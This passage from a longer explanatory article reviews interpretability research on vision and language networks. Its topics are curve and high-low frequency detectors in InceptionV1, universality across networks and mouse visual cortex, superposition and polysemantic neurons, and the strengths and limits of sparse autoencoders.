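The later neuron responds to the whole arch, weakly to an incomplete one, and not at all to small arches in the wrong places. The sides of a real arch slope, so the example assumes the small-arch neuron also responds to slightly tilted arches. The arrangement in InceptionV1 is more refined, and an early detector at a slightly different orientation often has larger weights on the side of the curve it matches better.

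The curve detectors in 3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but those in 3b do not. The negative weights probably explain this difference, because inhibition from detectors of the opposite orientation would remove the weak response.

The connections to the next layer, 4a, also fit the explanation. The neurons that rely most on the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Some of these neurons were hard to name. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. The photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team offered it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since someone has to decide whether to call such a neuron a curve detector or a cup detector.

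Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of the many small weights. They saw nothing among the weights to suggest a second cause of firing, but small weights can add up. If all inputs are 1, a thousand weights of 0.01 contribute as much as five weights of 2. Some other kind of image could therefore still activate the neurons, and they ruled out only that such images are common and activate them strongly. Setting all the unexplained weights to zero and repeating the experiments would directly test how much those weights matter.

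### The same weights, rotated

The weights for one curve detector look much like a rotated copy of the weights for another. If we turn the grid for large arches clockwise by 90 degrees, the weights of 2 move to the top middle, center right and bottom middle, forming the right side of a circle. If we connect this grid to an early neuron that detects small curves bulging to the right, we get a detector for large curves bulging the same way.

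Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, borrowed a term from mathematics for this symmetry. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image around some point, f(x) lists the activations of the ten curve detectors at that point, and g is a rotation. In an ideal family with detectors 36 degrees apart, rotating the image by 36 degrees would move every activation one place along the list. Activations of (0, 5, 1, 0, …) would become (0, 0, 5, 1, …). For the weights W, the corresponding rule is

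W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T replaces each neuron with its rotated counterpart. The connection between two neurons depends only on how they are oriented relative to each other, apart from the rotation of the grid itself.

Ten early curve detectors and ten later ones are connected by 100 grids of weights. If the symmetry were perfect, a person would need to understand only ten of these grids, one for each possible difference in orientation. The whole curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, and its symmetries reduce the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. Olah and colleagues compared this to reverse-engineering a program and noticing that the same function occurs repeatedly in the code.

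In other InceptionV1 families, the neurons differ in size, in color or by a mirror reflection. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs become more prominent in the middle ones. The symmetry is only approximate. One neuron may have slightly different connections from the rest of its family, and someone who assumes perfect symmetry would miss the difference. Finding a family can require looking through many neurons by hand. Olah and colleagues selected four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing for their diagrams, which make the circuit look tidier than it is.

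Olah and colleagues also tested whether the same families would form under different conditions. They trained a network loosely modeled on InceptionV1, with half its neurons forced to have 16 rotated copies and the other half forced to ignore rotation. The network was untuned and its accuracy was "abysmal", but the layer corresponding to 3b again contained curve detectors, along with detectors for boundaries and for the direction of fur. They regarded this as a successful prediction. It was a modest one because the design guaranteed the rotated copies, but it didn't determine which features would be copied, and the network could have filled that layer with features that nobody recognized.

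### A replacement written by hand

Anyone who understands an algorithm should be able to write it down. In the 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program the team wrote to fill in the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, with curve detectors in the last. This was a clean-room reimplementation, meaning the team wrote the weights from its understanding of the algorithm instead of copying them from InceptionV1.

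The team then showed both sets of neurons the same drawn curves. According to *Curve Circuits*, the artificial neurons "approximate" the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons were less robust to changes in color and texture. Some of the weights that the explanation leaves out may provide the natural neurons' extra robustness, so the handwritten version is best understood as the core of the algorithm.

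This is strong evidence that the algorithm can detect curves, and it would be very hard to arrive at such an algorithm by guessing. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects curves the same way, because two programs can give similar answers by different methods. The visible pattern in the trained weights greatly reduces that worry. Drawn curves are also the easiest case, and a good match on them may not carry over to photographs with fur and shadows.

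A more demanding test is to put the artificial neurons into the trained network and see whether the network still works. The interpretability researcher Nanda reports in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* that the team substituted them into the circuit and compared performance, but gives no figure for the effect on accuracy. Nanda calls the curve work a "gold standard" but adds that several of its techniques won't generalize.

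### A week that took months

The team first estimated that understanding the curve family would take a week, but it took months. At three months for every ten neurons, studying the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1, a tiny model by today's standards, would take 250 years. This overestimates the time, because the team spent part of those months developing reusable methods, such as drawing test images and editing circuits. Not all of these methods carry over to complex features, since curves are easy to draw but generating dog heads from every angle requires a three-dimensional model. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues expected arguments from the weights to remain easy to apply to such features.

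The team's main reply was that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance, and it reported understanding the basics of the curve detectors as soon as it saw them. The months of study supported that first impression and added details that could not have been seen at a glance, such as the fragility and an odd preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, which the team called combing. It considered several explanations for combing, including the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but did not settle on one.

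But a single success with an unusually simple feature is weak evidence of how often first impressions are right. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a curve detector but turned out to respond to cups and pans. In 2017, a neuron that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads turned out to respond to fur. Nanda recounts a starker example from BERT, an early language model, in which researchers examined a neuron by looking at the text that activated it most. Within any one dataset the examples had a clear common theme, but the theme changed completely from one dataset to another, so someone who had looked at only one would have been confident in a badly incomplete explanation.

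A glance is therefore a good way to form a hypothesis and choose which neurons to study further. It isn't enough to rule out rare behavior, which is often what matters for safety. In the 2023 talk, Olah similarly said that real confidence requires the kind of detailed investigation that the curve detectors received. Olah guessed that reverse-engineering any interesting network is probably harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, without knowing anything about it. Olah thought this would make the task extremely difficult but not impossible, and that researchers could start with small parts and gradually extend them.

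Researchers have since automated some of this work. One program removes connections that barely affect a model's output, and it recovered a circuit that people had found by hand in the language model GPT-2 Small. Other researchers have automated the search for circuits in vision networks. These programs save a lot of searching by finding which connections matter, but they don't explain what those connections compute. A newer approach deals with the many small weights by training language models in which most weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain. The resulting circuits are unusually easy to understand, but researchers have struggled to keep them readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

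## High-low frequency detectors (2021): do different networks, and brains, learn the same features?

Researchers might have guessed in advance that a network would have curve detectors, and neuroscientists had already found similar neurons in animals. While cataloging the early layers of InceptionV1, the Clarity team also found fifteen neurons it had not expected. They are in layer 3a, just before the curve detectors, and they respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread. The name refers to spatial frequency, which is high in gravel, where brightness alternates over short distances, and low in a cloudless sky.

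An unexpected feature is a better test of whether people can understand networks than an expected one. Someone who expects curves may see them in an ambiguous picture, and a method that starts from a fixed list of concepts, as Network Dissection does, can't find anything outside the list. The team could hardly have read high-low frequency detectors into the network, because it didn't have the idea until it saw the neurons. Olah and colleagues recall that these neurons confused them at first and seemed simple only in retrospect. The case is evidence against the worry that circuits research works only for features people already have in mind. But a feature that can be described in one sentence is fairly easy to understand, so this success is only weak evidence that people can understand the neurons nobody has managed to describe.

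### What the neurons respond to

Feature visualization produced the contrast between fine and coarse texture every time, even with the diversity term. The photographs that activated the neurons most strongly often showed a detailed object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the metal mesh of a microphone. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its smooth screen, or the text of a watermark. The neurons are not simply boundary detectors, because they can also fire where the texture changes but no object ends.

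The team also drew test images with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, then rotated them and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

These tests were less thorough than those for curve detectors. The article describes the photographs that activate the neurons most strongly, but it doesn't describe a hand-labeled sample across the full range of activations, so it is hard to tell how often weak activations have some other cause.

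### Two ingredients, arranged in space

A network could build such a neuron in at least two ways. It could combine smaller detectors that already have an orientation, as it does for curves, or it could place unoriented detectors for fine and coarse texture side by side. The weights show that InceptionV1 mostly does the second.

The strongest inputs to neuron 3a:110 come from two groups of earlier neurons. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the opposite. The same two groups supply all the high-low frequency detectors, with different spatial arrangements for different orientations.

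To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues applied a version of the matrix factorization from Building Blocks to the weights. The factorization summarizes the connections as two factors, each with a list of earlier neurons and a map of where they excite or inhibit the detector. The researchers then showed the network textures drawn with a single frequency. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the texture's orientation had little effect on either.

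Suppose that F measures fine texture and C measures coarse texture on each side of the receptive field. A simplified detector for fine texture on the left is

activation = max(0, F(left) − F(right) + C(right) − C(left))

| Image | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 3 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 6 | 6 |
| Fine everywhere | 3 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | 0 − 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
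| Coarse left, fine right | 0 − 3 + 0 − 3 = −6 | 0 |

Uniform texture cancels out, whether fine or coarse, leaving only the contrast in the right direction. Rotating the arrangement gives a detector for another orientation.

The tidy result could partly reflect the network's design, because InceptionV1 passes the signals between these layers through a few intermediate neurons, which is rather like a factorization. However, the team found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck. One earlier neuron also seemed to be an exception, because it already detects texture contrasts and might have passed on its orientation. Its weights suggest that the detector instead uses it as more evidence of fine texture.

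The next layer uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in layer 3b most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries by combining changes in frequency with ordinary edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines. It responds similarly whichever side has the finer texture, which makes sense because an object in focus can be on either side of a blurred background. Other neurons have negative weights where an object should be continuous, so a change in texture there counts as evidence against the object. This account is based on reading the weights. The article reports no experiment in which the team removed the detectors and measured the effect on boundary detection.

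### The same family in other networks

*Zoom In* offered "anecdotal" evidence for universality, mainly curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors found in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was true, but did not know whether these low-level features were typical.

Earlier researchers had found neurons with highly correlated activations in different networks. Olah and colleagues thought this was suggestive but not decisive, because a fur detector in one network could correlate strongly with a dog detector in another, since dog fur and dog bodies usually appear together. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to identify the same feature in many networks and then show that the same pattern of weights produces it.

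*High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly meets this standard. Schubert and colleagues found individual neurons of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. They also factorized the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and found one factor for fine texture and one for coarse texture, with nearly opposite spatial arrangements. This is better evidence than a correlation, because a different feature that merely accompanies frequency contrasts would probably not be built the same way.

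This evidence still comes from a few similar networks. All are convolutional, and most were trained to classify ImageNet, where sharp objects against blurred backgrounds are common. For a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead, the article shows only three "candidate" detectors. Schubert and colleagues expected the family to form with most practical datasets, but accepted that someone could construct a dataset where it would not. The results support universality for early features in convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs, but are much weaker evidence for it in different tasks, other kinds of network or later layers.

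### A similar feature in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues also wrote in *Zoom In* that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if researchers used artificial networks to predict a feature unknown in biology and then found it there. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

In 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. Textbooks describe two main types of neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Simple cells respond to an edge at one position, and complex cells respond to an edge of a given orientation even if its position shifts slightly. Ding and colleagues found many neurons whose receptive field has two parts. One part responds to a particular texture even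 when the texture shifts, while the other responds only to a fixed pattern.

They used a method called an inception loop:

1. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet for half a second each, and recorded thousands of neurons through a microscope.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict how each neuron would respond to any image.
3. For each neuron they selected, they generated the image that excited its model most, followed by 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but still reached at least 85 percent of that response in the model.
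4. They showed these images to the same neurons in the living mouse.

The third step applies feature visualization with a diversity term to a model of a brain cell. The models covered 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, and the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after adjusting for noise. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images from this method produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image. Ding and colleagues then built images from a fixed part and a part with a shifting texture. These produced 86 percent of the response to the varied images, whereas a shifting texture across the whole receptive field produced 31 percent.

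The mouse neurons resemble InceptionV1's detectors in the frequencies they prefer. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 77 percent preferred a higher frequency in the part with the shifting texture than in the fixed part, and about 5 percent preferred the opposite. The researchers measured these preferences in models of the neurons. The neurons varied continuously between the textbook extremes, so the 77 percent are not a separate type of cell. The phrase "newly discovered nerve cells" in the headline of the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) makes the division sound sharper than it is.

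The recordings in living mice are good evidence that the convolutional models did not impose the two-part structure on the results. To test whether the models imposed the frequency preference, the researchers put simulated simple and complex cells through the same procedure and found hardly any such preference.

### Was it a successful prediction?

In its discussion, the paper says the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks and "may be a common feature shared between biological and artificial visual systems" for detecting boundaries. The abstract of an April 2025 preprint went further, suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", but the published abstract doesn't include that claim.

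The 2020 suggestion doesn't seem to have guided the study. The project grew out of earlier work on inception loops, which looked for whatever excites a neuron without assuming a particular feature. Its 2022 conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, already describes responses that tolerate shifts in only part of the receptive field, but it mentions neither spatial frequency nor artificial detectors. Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues thanked in *Zoom In* for discussing connections with neuroscience, is not listed as an author on that abstract or the 2023 preprint. Sanborn is listed on the 2025 version, whose abstract also makes the comparison with artificial networks. The team most likely noticed the resemblance afterwards, though the published record doesn't rule out earlier conversations.

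This makes the match more convincing in one respect, because the neuroscientists were not looking for it. But nobody had said how similar the biological neurons would have to be for the prediction to succeed, and the two clearly differ. The fine-texture input in InceptionV1 responds to high frequencies in general, while the mouse neurons are more selective. When the researchers replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one that suited another neuron, the response fell to 74 percent. When they varied the photographs in one part of the receptive field, frequency was only weakly related to the predicted response, with a median correlation of 0.09 for the shifting part and −0.14 for the fixed part. Frequency contrast, which defines the detectors in InceptionV1, is only one tendency among others in the mouse neurons.

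The two-part neurons were new to biology, but the visual cue was already known. Ding and colleagues cite research from 1986 showing that people use spatial frequency to tell objects from backgrounds, often seeing the finer region as the object.

The study is moderately good evidence that a brain and an artificial network can arrive at a similar cue for finding objects. The mice saw ImageNet only during the experiment, so training on the same photographs can't explain the resemblance. The study isn't evidence that the circuits are the same. Ding and colleagues examined a dataset that maps connections between neurons, but only 19 neurons on the sending side met their criteria, and they left open how a neuron's inputs produce its two-part response.

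### One task, two algorithms

The strongest evidence against universality comes from tasks so small that researchers can work out the network's whole algorithm. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 11 = 8. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small network solves it by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that other networks trained on the same task use a different method.

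On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 5 are at 90 and 150 degrees. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 240 degrees, which is 8. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two positions, which gives a point toward 4 o'clock. For 9 + 11, which also equals 8 on the clock, the average is toward 10 o'clock, exactly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its average on the line through the center that connects these two directions. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines cut the circle like a pizza.

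The two methods also behave differently. If α and β are the angles of the two inputs and γ is the angle of a possible answer, the scores are roughly

clock score = cos(α + β − γ)
pizza score = |cos((α − β) / 2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1. The pizza score is 0.87 for 3 + 5 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the center, which lies on every line. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and that some networks used more than one at once.

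Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on a broader class of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as finding the result of two reshufflings in a row. They concluded that the networks all used one general method, which represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and which sets a network learned, and in what order, appeared arbitrary. In modular addition, one network might arrange the numbers around a circle in steps of one, and another in steps of five.

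Both results refute the idea that a task determines the circuit. The networks still have something in common, since the clock and pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles. How different two algorithms are also depends on how abstractly one describes them. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the various solutions to modular addition are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reshufflings and disputed the matrix explanation, arguing that the networks use smaller groups within the full group of reshufflings. Such disagreements about what one small network computes make it hard to tell whether two networks compute the same thing.

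### How much do two networks share?

In larger networks, researchers have to measure similarity without knowing the complete algorithm. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues trained a single dictionary of features on three vision models. The shared features ranged from colors and textures to parts of objects, which suggests that the overlap extends beyond the early features of the Circuits thread. But the training rewards features from one model that help reconstruct the activations of the others, so the method favors shared features and can't show how much the models differ.

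Comparing separately trained dictionaries has the opposite problem, because it can make similar models look different. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, changing only the random starting weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent of them. A similar figure for two different models would therefore be weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

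The same caution applies to circuits. Researchers commonly assume that circuits with different structures use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by keeping the task fixed and varying only how often the input tokens (words or pieces of words) had occurred in the training data. Judged by structure, the circuits appeared to specialize in common or rare tokens, even though the task was the same. Different weights can also compute the same function, for example when one layer applies a rotation that the next layer undoes. To establish that two circuits really differ, researchers need to compare what they do as well as which parts they contain.

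Olah and colleagues had allowed for an intermediate possibility, in which some of what researchers learn from one network applies to others and the rest has to be worked out from scratch. The evidence best supports this version of universality. Similar vision networks seem to share some early features and even the circuits behind them, and the mouse study makes it more plausible that some of these features are useful to any system that sees. The strong version, in which the same task always produces the same circuit, is false even for addition on a clock. Researchers could use a catalog of known circuits to decide what to look for in a new network, but they would still have to check which ones it had learned.

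## Dog heads and cars (2020): a circuit that could be read and neurons that could not

*Zoom In* also included two examples from later layers, where a skeptic who accepted the evidence for curve and high-low frequency detectors could still doubt that anyone can read the weights behind a neuron. One was a surprisingly orderly circuit for recognizing dogs' heads. The other was a car detector whose signal, one layer later, was spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

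### Two pathways for one head

About a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so InceptionV1 unsurprisingly has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit through four layers. For three layers, one group of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored group responds to heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Both groups then excite the same later neurons, which respond to a dog's head facing either way.

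Suppose L and R measure the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the image. A stripped-down version of the circuit is

left = max(0, L − R)
right = max(0, R − L)
head = left + right

| Image | L | R | left | right | head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Jumble of eyes, snouts and fur | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

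A neuron that added L and R would respond twice as strongly to the jumble as to a real head. Olah and colleagues compared the circuit to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They were somewhat surprised that training could produce it, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

The grids of weights show where each part has to be. The neuron for right-facing heads excites a neuron for heads with necks only if the head is on the right. In the merging step, the positive weights for the two directions extend to opposite sides of the center, so the snouts end up at the same point.

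The team tested this circuit by removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks. Olah reported in the 2020 talk that the network then misclassified animals that faced right. The explanation predicts this result, because there would be no reason for a network without separate pathways to fail in one particular direction. The edit is good evidence that the detector matters for right-facing animals, but it doesn't show that the pathways inhibit each other or merge, which the team inferred from the weights. Parts of a head also influence the later head detectors through connections that bypass both pathways. Olah and colleagues planned an article analyzing the circuit in depth and testing it with further edits, but no article in the Circuits thread is about dog heads.

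They called the arrangement "unioning over cases" and considered it a motif, a term from systems biology for a pattern that recurs in many circuits. The rotated copies of curve detectors are another motif. Olah and colleagues suggested that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, since understanding one motif helps in understanding every circuit that contains it.

### A neuron for cats and cars

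Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It is the neuron whose varied pictures in *Feature Visualization* had no common theme. The pictures contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that cats and cars might share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The neurons at the end of the dog-head circuit also respond to images that look different, but they aren't polysemantic, because all of those images show a dog's head.

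Researchers can describe each case in which a polysemantic neuron fires, but it is much harder to tell what its weights are for. Suppose 4e:55 has a positive weight to a later neuron. If the later neuron detects only cars, the weight probably exists because of the car fronts, and the excitation from cat faces is a side effect that other weights have to cancel. If the later neuron also has several meanings, the weight could exist because of any pairing of their meanings. Two neurons with five meanings each have 25 possible connections between meanings, all sharing the same weights, and a chain of three such neurons has 125 possible paths.

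The car detector suggested why polysemantic neurons form. This neuron, in layer 4c, responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no comparable neuron for cars and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly seem to detect other things, especially dogs.

The network had a neuron for cars alone and only afterwards mixed its signal with others, so its mixed neurons didn't simply reflect a failure to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues therefore concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They called the phenomenon superposition and argued that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can distinguish them by the combination of active neurons.

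### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to store three features, A, B and C. It assigns each feature a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the first neuron's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. If several features are present, their directions add up. In this example the two neurons can have negative activations, and the ReLU comes afterwards. To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the products.

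| Features present | Activations | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the readouts for the other two are wrong, but the ReLU removes the errors. With two present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three, the directions cancel and each reads 0. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

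The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. Suppose each feature is present with the same probability, independently of the others, and we add up the squared errors of the three readouts.

| Probability of each feature | Average error, three features at 120 degrees | Average error, C ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 percent | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Ignoring one of the features is better when they are common, but superposition reduces the error by a factor of more than 60 when they are rare. Larger layers have far more room. A layer of n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

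*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training actually produces such arrangements. The researchers used artificial data, so they knew what the features were. Their small networks had to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then reconstruct it:

h = W × x
reconstruction = max(0, Wᵀ × h + b)

When the features were often active, a network stored only as many as it had dimensions and ignored the rest, but it stored more when they were rare. As features became rarer, they first formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, then other shapes, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions. These arrangements changed abruptly. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it couldn't remove the errors. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features, so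 superposition can be useful for computation as well as storage.

This shows that ordinary training can cause superposition. It's weaker evidence about large networks, and the researchers thought the neat geometric shapes might be partly peculiar to their toy models. In the 2023 talk, Olah said that, under the hypothesis, the network researchers observe is a larger one, with mostly inactive neurons, folded on top of itself. Olah expected that how useful mechanistic interpretability would be for safety would depend largely on progress with superposition. Unless researchers understand how a network stores its features, the network could always behave in ways their explanation doesn't cover.

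### Unfold the network or train a cleaner one?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with a separate neuron for each feature, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) offered a more modest solution, removing the parts of a vision network that a neuron did not need for its response to particular images. A neuron with two meanings could then have a smaller circuit for each.

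Training a network without superposition seemed feasible for a while. "Toy Models of Superposition" reported that a penalty on activations easily removed superposition from its small networks, although they then performed worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave up on this approach for language models after several attempts. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

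Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each requires a different next word. The training loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word.

| When the neuron is on | Probability of the correct word | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only for A | 1 for A, 1/3 for B, C and D | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
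| For A and B | 1/2 for all four | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The neuron with two meanings has the lower loss, so training favors it even though superposition is impossible. Superposition is therefore not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The argument depends on this type of loss and concerns sparse activations. The more recent language models mentioned with curve detectors, in which most weights are zero, take a different approach to the same goal.

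### How a sparse autoencoder works

That left the option of unfolding a network after training. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, E × (x − b) + c)
reconstruction = b + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1 in the original layer, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder's weights E and the biases b and c to reduce

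loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalizes feature activations, so the autoencoder has to rebuild x from only a few features. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The three features at 120 degrees show why this can work. The autoencoder receives only the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If its dictionary contains the directions of A, B and C, it can rebuild each list perfectly with a single feature activation of 1. A dictionary with the four directions along the neuron axes could also rebuild them perfectly, but B would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. The penalty therefore favors the dictionary that matches the original features. This works because the features appear one at a time. If A and B always appeared together, the penalty would not favor separating them.

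Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with 512 neurons in the layer they studied. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, which they found much easier to interpret than the neurons. But they could not find a satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, comparable to the test error used for ordinary networks.

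### Back to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) returned to the network where the problem had first come up and trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the five early layers that the Clarity team had cataloged. To make sure the network was the same, Gorton compared a widely used copy of InceptionV1 with the original and corrected small differences in one layer that significantly changed the copy's behavior.

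The ten original curve neurons left gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features with drawn curves, as the Clarity team had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network had represented these curves in combinations of neurons that nobody had thought to examine. This is better evidence than attractive pictures, because the orientations of the drawings and the gaps were both known in advance.

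Gorton also examined a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion but also shows that a setting chosen by the researcher affects which features appear.

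The autoencoder split other neurons in a similar way. The Clarity team had been unable to categorize one neuron in the second layer, and the autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrasts and more complex patterns. It split a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur. For each feature, Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, not only the strongest.

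Gorton called the paper a "very early report" and believed these examples were representative, but did not test this systematically. In each of the last two layers studied, the autoencoders covered only one branch of the network. The study also stopped at layer 3b, well before the car detector in 4c and the cat and car neuron in 4e. It showed that the method works on some of the Clarity team's unsolved cases, but did not test it on the ones that had made superposition famous.

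### Do the features belong to the network?

By 2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to much larger language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. They found many features that people could name, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Their reconstructions still accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, so a fairly good reconstruction doesn't mean that an autoencoder has found the right features. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed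 number of active features for each input, recovered 43 percent under the same conditions and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. All four designs mostly missed the rare features, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for rare, dangerous behavior.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or nearly random. Fully trained autoencoders did only slightly better on the usual tests, when they should have done much better.

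| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of features predict their activations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a similar problem. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, often produced features with about the same interpretability scores as those from trained models. Both studies show that high scores on these tests are poor evidence that the features are real, though neither shows that the features of trained models are meaningless.

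There may not be one correct dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained one autoencoder on the dictionary of another. The new autoencoder split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If researchers can keep splitting features like this, the size of the dictionary partly determines what counts as a feature. Leask and colleagues suggested that researchers who don't need fundamental units could choose a size that suits their task.

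### Are they useful anyway?

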